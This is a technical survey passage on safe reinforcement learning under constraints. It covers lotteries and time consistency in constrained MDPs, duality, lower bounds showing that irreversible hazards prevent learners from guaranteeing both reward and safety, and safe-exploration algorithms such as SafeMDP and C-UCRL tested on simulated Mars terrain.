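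The program includes only the expected number of risky steps, which can be the same whether the risk is spread evenly across a fleet or concentrated in a few robots chosen at random. Suppose an owner has many robots that can't be repaired, and the limit on ruin is 0.01. Each robot could take ten fast steps over its lifetime. Alternatively, one robot in a hundred, chosen at random, could go fast until it breaks, which takes 1,000 steps on average. Both plans use about ten fast steps per robot and wreck about one robot in a hundred. But the difference matters to someone who works beside one of the robots and would want to know whether it was chosen.

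One argument for accepting lotteries is that chance outside the planner's control can have the same effect. In the earlier example, a robot is equally likely to end up in a safe town or in a city where crossing carries a 2% risk of ruin, so its overall risk is 1%. If a 1% limit permits that plan, it is hard to see why it should forbid a robot already in the city to toss a coin and cross only on heads, which carries the same risk. But one could equally conclude that the limit should have forbidden the first plan, as a sample-path constraint does.

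A designer who rejects lotteries can require every policy in the draw to satisfy the limit by itself. How much reward is lost depends on whether the risk can be divided. In the three-state example the loss is very small, because the agent can try 21 times and then stop, which lowers its chance of success from 0.81 to 0.80. The city's crossing is a single event whose 2% risk can't be divided, so under a 1% limit and without a lottery, the robot has to stay where it is.

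### Plans that look wrong later

A planner who uses a lottery has to stick to the result. Suppose the agent in the three-state example draws "try", tries once and doesn't move. If its software computes a new plan at every step, with the same limit of 0.09, it draws again and tries with probability 0.9. Redrawing at every step amounts to a stationary policy with a ruin probability of 0.10, which exceeds the limit even though each plan satisfies it.

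The agent that stops after 21 tries has a similar problem. At that point it is unharmed and faces the same odds as at the start, so if it recalculated, it would allow itself another 21. It has to count the risks it has already taken, even though none of them harmed it.

*On constrained Markov decision processes*, Haviv's 1996 paper, shows that this kind of conflict doesn't require any deliberate randomising. *On Bellman’s principle with inequality constraints* restates his example with its numbers. With probability one half, the process goes from its starting state into a first region, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it arrives at a junction, where the planner has the only decision to make:

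- Action a leads to a second region, which earns 10 per step.
- Action b leads to a third region, which earns 20 per step and has the process in bad states 10% of the time.

Once the process enters one of the three regions, it can't leave. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5%. From the starting state, choosing b gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, so the planner has to choose a. But a planner who starts at the junction with the same limit can choose b, since 10% is below 12.5%, and b earns twice as much as a. The only optimal policy from the starting state is therefore not optimal at the junction, which contradicts Bellman's principle of optimality.

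*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* replies that the limit at the junction should be what remains of the original limit. The first region contributes 10 percentage points to the average, which leaves 2.5 for the runs that reach the junction. Half of all runs reach it, so the limit there is 5%. With this limit, a is the right choice at the junction too.

The paper suggests that this probably wouldn't satisfy Haviv. An agent at the junction knows that it will never enter the first region, yet the bad states there rule out action b. The paper relates this to time consistency, the requirement that a decision shouldn't depend on events that the planner already knows can't happen. It also argues that a constraint should cover only what the planner controls, and nobody in the example controls whether the process enters the first region.

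Sample-path constraints avoid this defect. In Haviv's example, action b is the best choice at the junction under a sample-path constraint of 12.5%. But no policy meets that constraint from the starting state, because half of all runs spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the planner does.

### The shape of what policies can achieve

These difficulties have a geometric explanation. Each occupation measure is a point whose coordinates are the shares x(s,a). The points whose coordinates satisfy the balance condition and sum to one form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. In a unichain MDP, every point in the polytope is the occupation measure of some stationary policy, so the linear program and the search for a stationary policy are the same problem.

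In a weakly communicating MDP, stationary policies may not achieve every point in the polytope. *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) gives an example with two states in which the agent's action decides the next state. The machine with a busy and an idle mode has the same transitions, and its polytope is a triangle whose corners correspond to staying busy, staying idle and switching at every step.

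Suppose the machine starts busy. A stationary policy can stay busy forever, or switch to idle once and stay there. These are two corners of the triangle. The points between them on the edge represent a machine that divides its time between the modes but almost never switches. No stationary policy can do this, because a stationary policy that keeps returning to both modes spends a positive share of its time switching. Stationary policies thus reach every point of the triangle except those on the edge strictly between these two corners. This set isn't convex, since it contains the two corners but not their midpoint.

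Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that in a weakly communicating MDP, any point of the polytope can be reached from any starting state by a policy that may change over time. Under the policy they construct for a given point, the shares of time in a single run converge to that point with probability one. The probability that the shares are still off by more than ε after t steps falls exponentially in ε²t.

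No such policy exists in the three-state example. The lottery achieves the point with coordinates 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10, which are the shares of runs that end up at the goal, in the forbidden state and at the start. Each run ends up entirely in one of these states, so the agent can't achieve the mixture within one run as the machine does.

A textbook theorem that Mannor and Tsitsiklis cite covers both cases. For any MDP and starting state, the achievable points are exactly the weighted averages of the points that deterministic stationary policies achieve. A single random draw among these policies is therefore always enough to attain the best expected value. With one cost limit, the draw needs at most two policies, because the best permitted point lies at a corner or on an edge of the set of achievable points.

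### When a price can replace the limit

The missing edge could cause trouble for the algorithms that replace the cost limit with a penalty. They rely on strong duality. For a penalty weight λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the highest value that any stationary policy can give to

average reward + λ × (τ − average cost).

Strong duality holds if the smallest D(λ) equals the best average reward under the constraint. The usual proof applies the duality theorem for linear programs, which needs a polytope. In their paper on weakly communicating CMDPs, Yu and colleagues prove strong duality even though the set that stationary policies reach may not be convex. Their proof rests on three inclusions:

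- Every occupation measure of a stationary policy lies in the polytope.
- Every corner of the polytope is the occupation measure of some stationary policy.
- So is every point in the polytope's relative interior, meaning every point that isn't on its boundary.

Each corner of the polytope corresponds to some stationary policy, and stationary policies can get arbitrarily close to any boundary point from the inside. The constrained problem therefore has the same best value over stationary policies as over the whole polytope, even if no stationary policy attains it. (If the constraint can only just be met, the permitted points form a face of the polytope, and the best of them is a corner.) Linear programming duality applies over the polytope. For each fixed λ, the penalised problem has no constraint left, so its maximum over the polytope is at a corner. D(λ) is therefore the same for stationary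 policies as for the polytope.

In the machine example, the machine earns 1 for each step on which it stays busy, every busy step costs 1, and τ is 0.5. Staying busy has a penalised value of 1 − 0.5λ, staying idle has 0.5λ, and constant switching has 0. The largest of these is smallest at λ = 1, where D is 0.5. This equals the best value under the constraint, which stationary policies approach but never attain. However, knowing this λ is not enough to find the policy, because staying busy and staying idle tie for the highest penalised value at λ = 1, but staying busy breaks the limit and staying idle earns nothing.

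Yu and colleagues warn that the second and third inclusions may fail in multichain CMDPs. They obtain the third from a stationary policy that keeps revisiting every non-transient state, and such a policy may not exist when there are regions the agent can't leave. They leave open whether strong duality over stationary policies still holds.

The three-state example shows that it can fail. Its polytope is a triangle whose corners represent waiting forever, always being at the goal and always being in the forbidden state. From the start state, stationary policies reach only two points of the triangle, the waiting corner and the point with weight 0.9 on the goal and 0.1 on the forbidden state.

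With the limit at 0.09, waiting has a penalised value of 0.09λ and always trying has 0.9 − 0.01λ. These are equal at λ = 9, where D reaches its minimum of 0.81. The best stationary policy within the limit has a value of 0. The lottery achieves exactly the dual value, so there is no gap if the agent may draw lots or count its tries. This also explains a weakness that Omidi and colleagues find in the earlier method of Ávila and Junca, which penalises entering the bad set and then computes a stationary policy. In this example, the best such policy always tries if the penalty is below 9 and always waits if it is above 9, so no penalty makes the agent try for a while and then stop.

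## Why can no unaided learner guarantee both reward and safety?

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can calculate how many risky steps a limit on ruin allows. A learner that starts without knowing them must learn them by acting, and if failure is permanent, the action that reveals them may also end the run. For some pairs of environments, no learner can keep both its regret and its cumulative violation sublinear, however it explores or randomises.

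### Two worlds behind one door

Suppose a robot works in a room with one door. Staying in the room gives a reward of 0.5 per step and has no cost. The robot can go through the door at any time, but it can't come back. The step through the door gives no reward. In the workshop world, the door leads to a workshop where the robot earns a reward of 1 per step forever. In the shaft world, it leads to an absorbing failure state with no reward and a cost of 1 per step. The robot knows these rewards and costs, and it knows that staying is safe. It doesn't know which world it is in, and it can't find out from inside the room.

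Let x be the probability that the robot has gone through the door by step T/2. Everything the robot observes before going through is the same in both worlds, so x is the same in both, even if the robot randomises, counts its steps, or knows T.

In the workshop world, the robot is still in the room at step T/2 with probability 1 − x. It has then earned 0.5 less than the benchmark on each of T/2 steps, and it can't make up the loss because no later step earns more than the benchmark. Therefore

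expected regret ≥ (1 − x)T/4.

In the shaft world, the robot spends at least T/2 steps in the shaft with probability x. The threshold allows a total cost of τT, so

expected violation ≥ xT/2 − τT.

Sublinear regret requires x to approach 1 as T grows, whereas sublinear violation requires x to end up at or below 2τ. These requirements conflict if τ is below 0.5. With τ = 0.01, if a robot keeps its violation sublinear, x is at most about 0.02 in a long run, so its regret is at least about 0.245T. The halfway point is arbitrary, and dividing the run after the first 1% of steps gives the same conclusion for any τ below 0.99.

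Randomizing the choice doesn't help much. If the robot goes through the door at the start with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays forever, it barely meets the limit in the shaft world, and its expected regret in the workshop world is still about 0.495T.

The Slater condition holds in both worlds, since staying has zero cost, but the assumption that the environment is weakly communicating fails. If a ladder led out of the shaft and the climb took ten steps on average, the robot could look behind the door once, and the excess cost would be about ten.

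In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call a simpler version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits an earlier form to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. In that form, the two worlds differ only in which action leads to a reward of 1 per step and which to 0. Whichever action a learner takes first, its regret after m steps is m in one of the worlds. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of m/2 in both.

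In that problem every learner has to gamble because it has only two options. The room with the door adds a third, so a learner can be perfectly safe if it gives up the guarantee on reward. *REGAL* (Tewari, 2012) keeps the guarantee on reward by working only with weakly communicating MDPs.

### Small hazards are no easier to learn

An example in which one step through a door determines everything may seem contrived, since many real actions are only slightly dangerous each time. A learner might hope to measure that danger before it does any harm.

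Suppose the unrepairable robot from earlier is testing whether the unknown hazard of its fast action is below 0.001. If the hazard were exactly 0.001, the probability of n fast steps without a failure would be 0.999^n. This falls to 5% at about n = 3,000, so the robot needs about 3,000 failure-free fast steps to conclude with 95% confidence that the hazard is lower.

But 0.999^n is also the probability that a robot with a true hazard of 0.001 per trial survives n trials. If such a robot attempts all 3,000, it has about a 95% chance of failing, and the test is convincing only because most robots with that hazard would fail it.

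Under a limit of 1% on ruin, the robot can make only ten trials at a hazard of 0.001. Ten trials without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only hazards above about 26%. For a hazard of one in a million, the limit allows about 10,000 trials, but ruling out higher hazards at the same confidence takes three million. For any small hazard, this test needs about 300 times as many trials as the limit allows.

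The trials are less dangerous if the true hazard is far below the level being tested. At a hazard of 0.0001 per trial, a robot that attempts 3,000 trials has a 26% chance of failing. The risk stays below 1% only if the true hazard is below about 3.4 in a million, and the robot doesn't know in advance whether it is.

The two-world argument also applies here. Suppose the fast action has a hazard of either 0 or 0.001. If the robot's regret is sublinear when the hazard is 0, the share of slow steps shrinks toward zero and the number of fast steps grows without limit. When the hazard is 0.001, the robot behaves the same way until it fails. It therefore fails in the first half of almost every long run, and its constraint violation grows in proportion to T.

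Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that a learner never observes the probability of catastrophe on a step. In practice it sees at most whether a catastrophe happened, though they allow that it might sometimes detect close calls. They also replace sublinear regret with a stricter goal that the total probability of catastrophe over the run, not just the average per step, must approach that of a reference policy.

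### Why optimism does harm here

An optimistic learner values an untried action by its best possible outcome. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a simple version of this approach, the R-MAX algorithm, which adds a bonus equal to the highest possible reward to every transition the learner doesn't yet know well.

Optimism works well if the learner can always return. Either the action is as good as the learner estimated, or the learner corrects its estimate and goes elsewhere. In the door example, an optimistic robot compares a known reward of 0.5 per step with a possible 1 per step and goes through the door on the first step. In the shaft world, it discovers its mistake only after it can no longer return.

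Small hazards don't slow an optimistic learner down either. After any number of fast steps without a failure, a hazard of zero is still consistent with the data, so the robot keeps going fast until it fails.

Adding a cost constraint to the optimistic plan doesn't protect the robot. Before the robot has tried the door, UCB-CMDP, the algorithm of Singh and colleagues, can still choose the workshop world as its model. Going through the door has zero cost in that model, so the plan satisfies the constraint there.

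A pessimistic robot would assume there is a shaft and stay in the room, which gives a regret of 0.5T in the workshop world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a similar result from a small experiment. An agent chooses between two arms that give a reward with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher probability of reward is also a trap. The cautious agent doesn't estimate how likely it is to be in a risky world and plans for the worse case. In a relatively safe setting, its regret was substantially higher than that of ordinary Bayesian agents.

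A learner also can't do all its exploring early on. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers environments with "confusing" alternatives, which the learner can't rule out by following the best policy alone. An algorithm that has sublinear regret in these environments and starts new episodes rarely enough almost surely returns to exploring infinitely often. If each return carried a fixed risk of falling into a trap, the learner would be certain to fall into one eventually.

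### Doing as well as possible from here

One response is to weaken the guarantee by comparing the learner with the best policy from its current situation, rather than with a policy that acted optimally from the start. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines such a guarantee for very general environments, including ones with infinitely many states.

Let h be the history up to step t, V^π(h) the discounted future reward of the learner's policy π after that history, and V*(h) the highest value that any policy could achieve after the same history. Both are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

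V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as t grows.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of time steps on which they occur goes to zero.

A robot at the bottom of the shaft meets the strong version. No action there earns any reward, so V* and V^π are both zero, and the gap between them is zero on every later step. Similarly, if a constraint required only that the robot's average cost be as low as possible from its current state, the robot would meet it in the shaft, where the lowest possible average is 1. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent stuck in a "hell" state counts as optimal, and say this seems unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments.

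The table compares two robots, using a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.01.

| Robot | Regret, workshop world | Violation, shaft world | Later gap, workshop world | Later gap, shaft world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays | 0.5T | −0.01T | 0.4 | 0 |
| Goes through at once | 1 | About 0.99T | 0 | 0 |

Only the robot that goes through the door has a vanishing gap in both worlds. To keep the promise in the workshop world, a learner must go through the door sooner or later with probability one. Because it can't tell the worlds apart before then, it must also go through in the shaft world. The promise therefore makes a fall into the shaft certain as well as permissible. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that an optimistic learner keeps this promise for any finite class of environments, such as the two worlds here.

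Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that can't rule out any environment with computable probabilities. They prove that if near-maximal reward forever is not available in the true environment, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent makes any given event happen, with probability one, unless the event becomes inaccessible. Roughly, an event becomes inaccessible when the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

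The proof has two steps. First, suppose an agent stops trying some course of action after n tries, though it keeps getting the opportunity. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after try n + 1. The agent would permanently fall short of optimal reward in that environment, so an asymptotically optimal agent must try the course of action infinitely often. Second, if each try destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this bound equals the survival probability in the 3,000 trials.

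The word "incapacitated" may overstate the alternative. Cohen and colleagues note that it wouldn't suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself. A robot that permanently sealed the shaft would also satisfy the theorem without any harm. But such an escape has to be irreversible, because an agent that could unseal the shaft would eventually have to try that too.

The theorem also depends on how much the agent considers possible. If an agent could rule out that repeating a dangerous action would eventually reveal a reward, it wouldn't need to keep trying. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent that can take a certain reward of 0.5 or test an action that may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. Testing is worthwhile at the start, but after an unsuccessful test at step 100, the agent assigns a probability of 102/103 to the action never giving a reward, and further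 tests are worth less than the certain reward. The agent therefore stops exploring and is not asymptotically optimal, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given their result.

### Where the weaker promise is enough

If a mistake does limited damage, judging a learner from its current state ignores little that matters. For the wireless node, last week's delayed packets don't reduce what it can achieve this week, so an operator may mainly want to know whether the node still follows a poor policy.

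A learner whose expected gap goes to zero has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable and the discount function is well behaved. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls an environment recoverable if the expected loss from past mistakes vanishes over time. More precisely, the difference between the best value attainable after t − 1 steps of the best policy and the best value attainable after t − 1 steps of the worst policy must go to zero as t grows.

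Whether a weakly communicating environment is recoverable depends on how far ahead the learner looks. Suppose repair takes ten steps on average and a working robot earns 0.5 per step without further failures. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's value is 0.5 while it is working and about 0.24 just after a breakdown, however late in the run the breakdown happens. With a factor of 0.999, the value after a breakdown is about 0.495. A weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is therefore recoverable if the learner's horizon grows over time, but may not be if the discount factor is fixed.

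This guarantee also holds in far more environments than the earlier regret bounds do. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove it for a form of posterior sampling, the method that Provodin and colleagues use. The expected gap goes to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment, with no limit on diameter or mixing time. For sublinear regret, Leike and colleagues also have to assume recoverability, and they call this assumption unavoidable.

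### What can tell the two worlds apart

The lower bound depends on x being the same in both worlds. A learner can avoid the bound only if it goes through the door with probability close to 1 in the workshop world and close to 0 in the shaft world. It therefore needs either information that it can get without going through the door or a way to go through that doesn't put the run at risk.

Knowing a safe action isn't enough. The robot already knows that staying in the room is safe, but that doesn't help it find the workshop.

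Prior knowledge helps if it links the danger to something the robot can observe safely. For example, a draught under the door might indicate a shaft. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that safe exploration usually requires such correlations, because the learner has to find out about some states and actions before it visits them. Their example is a novice helicopter pilot who lifts off by a few centimetres and lands again, learning about the controls at a height where a mistake does little damage.

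Evidence gathered safely can be weak if there is enough of it. Suppose a sensor at the door identifies the right world 60% of the time, with independent errors. If the robot takes about 130 readings and follows the majority, it is wrong about 1% of the time. The number of readings needed to reduce the error probability to 1/T grows only like log T, so both regret and constraint violation can be sublinear.

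A prior that merely assigns probabilities to the two worlds gives weaker protection. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that maximises expected reward goes through the door if it believes the probability of a shaft is below 4/9. If it must also cap its ruin probability, averaged over its beliefs, at 1%, it can go through with probability 1 only if it believes the probability of a shaft is at most 1%. If there is a shaft, a robot that goes through is ruined under either rule, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the prior is.

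The information can also come from outside, such as from a mentor who knows what is behind the door. Finally, the robot can learn from failures that don't count against its own run, such as those in a simulator or of a replaceable test robot. The 3,000 trials at a hazard of 0.001 would then destroy three test robots on average, and the robot that uses the result would be unharmed, provided its own hazard is the same.

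## What can be guaranteed from a known safe policy or region?

The robot in the room with a door knows only that staying put is safe. A learner can do better if it knows a safe region to start from, can judge from inside that region whether nearby states are safe, and moves only to states from which it can get back. It can then explore without failing permanently, and the regret bounds for communicating environments apply inside the region. But it gives up any reward it could reach only by taking a step it can't undo.

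### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel call an environment "ergodic" if any state can be reached from any other under some policy, which is the communicating condition. They require the agent to preserve this property with a probability that the user chooses, rather than assuming that the environment has it.

Suppose an agent leaves its home state s₀ under an exploration policy π_o, and an operator recalls it at a random time T. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

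E_β[P(the agent gets back to s₀ using π_o up to time T and π_r afterwards)] ≥ δ.

Here β is the agent's belief, a probability distribution over possible environments, and E_β is the average over that belief. The safety level is δ, and a higher δ is stricter. In a communicating environment, every policy is δ-safe at every level.

For example, suppose the robot that can't be repaired has the working state W as its home and is recalled after 1,000 steps on average. If it always goes fast, it fails before the recall in about half of all runs. At a safety level of 0.98, it may go fast on about 2% of its steps. If it did this forever, it would fail after about 49,000 steps on average. The condition therefore limits the risk up to one recall, but not over an unlimited life.

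Moldovan and Abbeel reject three simpler definitions. Forbidding some states or actions is not enough, because the risk can depend on how often the agent repeats an action, as it does for the robot's fast action. Requiring every possible environment to have some way back is not enough either. If the way back is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent can't tell which, no single return policy works in both cases. Their definition therefore fixes the return policy before averaging over environments.

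The third definition uses the average of the possible environments, which can be misleading. Suppose an agent climbs down a ledge and believes with probability 0.8 that it can climb back up. If the ledge is too high, it will be too high on every attempt. But in the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 independently of the others, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to return.

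### A cautious approximation

Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard. To prove this, Moldovan and Abbeel turn a logical formula into an environment where the agent can leave a state only if a certain variable in the formula is true. The agent has some chance of getting home if and only if some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula, and deciding that is a standard NP-hard problem. The proof relies on one variable governing several states, and safe exploration also needs this kind of correlation.

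Their approximation keeps the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. For each state s and action a, the penalty term is

σ(s,a) = Σ E_β[min(0, P(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a))],

where P is the uncertain transition probability, p is its average under the belief, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The term is zero if the agent knows the transition and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the probability of return in the averaged model, with these terms added at every step, never exceeds the true probability under the belief.

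For the ledge, σ is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32. If v is the bound on the probability of return, then

v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2v,

which gives v = 0.6. The true value is 0.8, so the approximation doubles the probability of being stranded from 0.2 to 0.4. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in one of their experiments.

The agent then plans in two stages. First, it computes the return policy with the highest bound from each state, which is an ordinary MDP problem. Second, it looks for the exploration policy with the highest reward, including a bonus for visiting poorly known places, that keeps the bound at least δ. This is a constrained MDP, which linear programming can solve. The agent repeats both stages after every step because each observation changes its belief.

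### Exploring grids and Mars

In the first experiment, each square of a grid has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. Without the safety constraint, the agent soon dropped into places it couldn't leave. On randomly generated grids, the constraint increased the share of squares the agent explored.

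The second experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km stretch of real Martian terrain, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the uncertainty in the rover's height map, expressed as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
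|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| 0 (no constraint) | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Using the averaged model without penalties did no better, even at a level of 0.98. At a level of 1, the rover couldn't explore safely. Among the constrained rovers, those that accepted more risk learned more. The results come from a single area, so they show that the method can work there but not how often a rover would be stranded.

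The safety level also applies to each plan separately. In the published algorithm, the home state is the agent's current state, and the agent makes a new plan at every step. A level of 0.98 therefore doesn't limit the risk over the whole run to 2%. An agent that took 100 independent risks of 2% would have only a 13% chance of getting through all of them safely.

### Certifying new states from old ones

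Another approach certifies states instead of policies. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes that transitions are deterministic and known to the agent. Repeating a safe move then adds no risk, so the objection to marking states as safe does not apply.

The agent doesn't know the safety function r(s), which gives each state a number that must stay at or above a threshold h, but it can take noisy measurements of r at the states it visits. The method requires that r change by at most L per unit of distance between states, so that similar states have similar values, and that the agent know L. The agent models r with a Gaussian process, a probability model that gives an estimate of r and a confidence interval for every state.

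Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a set of safe states in which every state can reach every other. One state with an action that leads back to itself is enough. In each round, SafeMDP does the following:

- It certifies that a state s meets the threshold if some state s′ in the current set has a lower confidence bound l(s′) with l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.
- It keeps s only if the agent can reach it in one step from the current set.
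- It also requires a path from s back to the current set that passes only through states that meet the threshold.
- Among the states whose measurement might enlarge the set, it picks the one with the widest confidence interval, sends the agent there by the shortest safe path, and takes a measurement.

For example, let h be 0 and L be 1 per metre. If the lower bound at the edge of the set is 3, every state within 3 metres meets the threshold. A flat crater floor may pass this test but fails the return test if the climb out is too steep.

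Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted probability of error, the agent never visits a state below the threshold. After a finite number of measurements, the certified set also contains every state that any algorithm could certify safely to a chosen accuracy ε. This number grows with the size of the region and at least as fast as 1/ε².

They tested SafeMDP at the same Martian coordinates, on a 120 by 70 metre area divided into one-metre squares. Their rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the threshold at 25 degrees to leave a margin. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe action.

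| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| No return test | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety test | Crossed the crater's edge and took an unsafe action |
| Random actions | Took an unsafe action after some exploration |
| Both tests, but no preference for measurements that enlarge the set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |

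The experiment doesn't test the theorem directly. Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires, because the required ones would have made the rover very cautious. They also tuned the Gaussian process settings for this terrain. With these choices, they aimed for safety in each round rather than over all rounds together.

SafeMDP tries to certify the whole region even if the task needs only part of it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) reduces this effort with an add-on called GoOSE. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes a state to visit, and GoOSE takes only the measurements that help decide whether that state is safe. If GoOSE can't certify the state, it removes it from the options and the algorithm proposes another.

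### A communicating region inside a larger environment

These methods connect to average-cost theory through a restricted MDP. Take a set C of states, and in each of them allow only some of the actions, so that two conditions hold:

- No allowed action can lead out of C.
- From any state in C, some policy that uses only allowed actions reaches any other state in C.

The restricted MDP is then communicating, even if the full environment has absorbing failure states. Its diameter is finite because it excludes trips into or out of failure. SafeMDP produces such a set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that the agent can travel between any two certified states through states that meet the threshold, so the certified states and the states on those paths satisfy both conditions.

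A learner confined to C can use any of the algorithms for communicating or weakly communicating CMDPs, such as those of Chen and colleagues, provided that some policy inside C keeps the average cost below the threshold τ. The bounds on regret and violation hold against the best permitted policy that stays in C. If g_C is the average reward of that policy and g is the benchmark for the whole environment, then

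regret = (g − g_C)T + regret within C.

The second term is sublinear, but the first is zero only if the best policy inside the region is as good as the best policy overall.

A learner that already knows the transitions, as in SafeMDP, could instead learn the rewards and costs and then solve the linear program for the region. The regret bounds are more useful to a learner that knows which actions keep it inside C but not which states in C they lead to.

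This division also separates permanent harm, which the boundary of C prevents, from recurring costs, which the average-cost constraint limits. But the certificate may be wrong with probability δ. If every error leads to permanent failure at a cost of 1 per step, this risk counts against the same threshold τ as the ordinary costs.

A high probability of return isn't enough to make a region communicating. At a safety level of 0.98, each trip may carry a 2% risk of never getting back, so an agent that keeps making such trips forever is certain to be stranded eventually.

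### What the region leaves out

For the robot that can't be repaired, C contains only W, and the only allowed action is going slow. The best long-run average reward is 0.5 with or without this restriction.

In the workshop world, C contains only the room, so the restriction halves the attainable reward, even if the robot can see the workshop through a window in the door. The return test rejects every one-way step, including harmless ones.

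A small risk is sometimes worth taking. In the three-state example with a 9% limit on ruin, a lottery between trying and waiting has an average reward of 0.81. The returnable region contains only the start state, so an agent confined to it waits forever and earns nothing.

A designer could weaken the test so that a new state passes if the agent can stay safe forever after reaching it, even if it can't return. The robot could then go through the door if it could see that the workshop was safe. But it would have to choose between regions before trying them, since it couldn't come back to correct a poor choice.

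If every action has some hazard, no region satisfies the first condition. A robot with a slow-action hazard of 0.0001 and no repair can't even certify W, so a guarantee for it has to allow some risk or cover only a limited time.

### Starting from a safe policy

Zheng and Ratliff start from a policy instead of a region. Their agent is given the transition probabilities but not the rewards or costs. In their example, a Mars rover has a model of how it moves but not of how hazardous each place is. The agent also starts with a policy that meets the cost limit and keeps visiting every state without a fixed cycle.

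Their algorithm, C-UCRL, works in episodes. In episode k, it runs the starting policy for h steps to collect data. It then solves the linear program for known transitions, setting each unknown reward and cost to the top of its confidence interval, which makes the agent optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It follows the resulting policy for (k − 1)h steps.

The regret rate follows from the length of these episodes. By episode k, the agent has run the starting policy for about kh steps, so its estimates have errors of order 1/√k. Episode k lasts kh steps and therefore loses reward of order √k. Over K episodes, the losses add up to order K^(3/2). The number of steps T grows like K², so the regret is of order T^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. For a million steps, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

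With high probability, every policy that the agent uses has a long-run average cost within the limit. The agent therefore can't offset a policy that breaks the limit with a cautious one, which a bound on cumulative violation would allow. Single steps can still cost more than the limit, because the guarantee covers only long-run averages.

The regret proof also requires the starting policy to try every action in every state for a positive share of the time. The robot with ten-step repairs has such a policy, since it can go fast on half of its working steps and stay within the limit. The robot without repair has none, because the policy would have to visit F repeatedly and the robot cannot leave F. The designer could delete F and the fast action from the model, but would then have to decide in advance which actions are safe.

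### When the agent doesn't know how it moves

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption of known transitions but still assumes they are deterministic. A state is safe if the agent can get from it back into the starting region, which for a quadrotor might consist of hovering states.

The agent knows how fast the outcome of an action can change as the state or the action changes. In one simulation, a robot jumps along a line, and mud weakens its jumps from position 3 onwards and stops it completely at position 9. If the robot makes the same jump from two positions, the landing points are at most three times as far apart as those positions. Suppose the robot knows that a jump of −2 takes it from position 3 to position 1. From position 3.2, the same jump must land within 0.6 of position 1. That whole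 range is inside the starting region, which runs from −3 to 3, so 3.2 is safe too.

If the assumed rates of change are correct, this guarantee is certain rather than probable. In the simulation, robots that jumped at random got stuck after a few actions. But the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Bıyık and colleagues simulated only one dimension.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) allows unknown movement with bounded random disturbances. The agent starts in a known safe set and never resets. At each planning step, it chooses a plan that respects all the constraints and ends in the safe set under every model of its movement that fits the data so far. The agent must be able to return to the safe set, but it can make a new plan before doing so.

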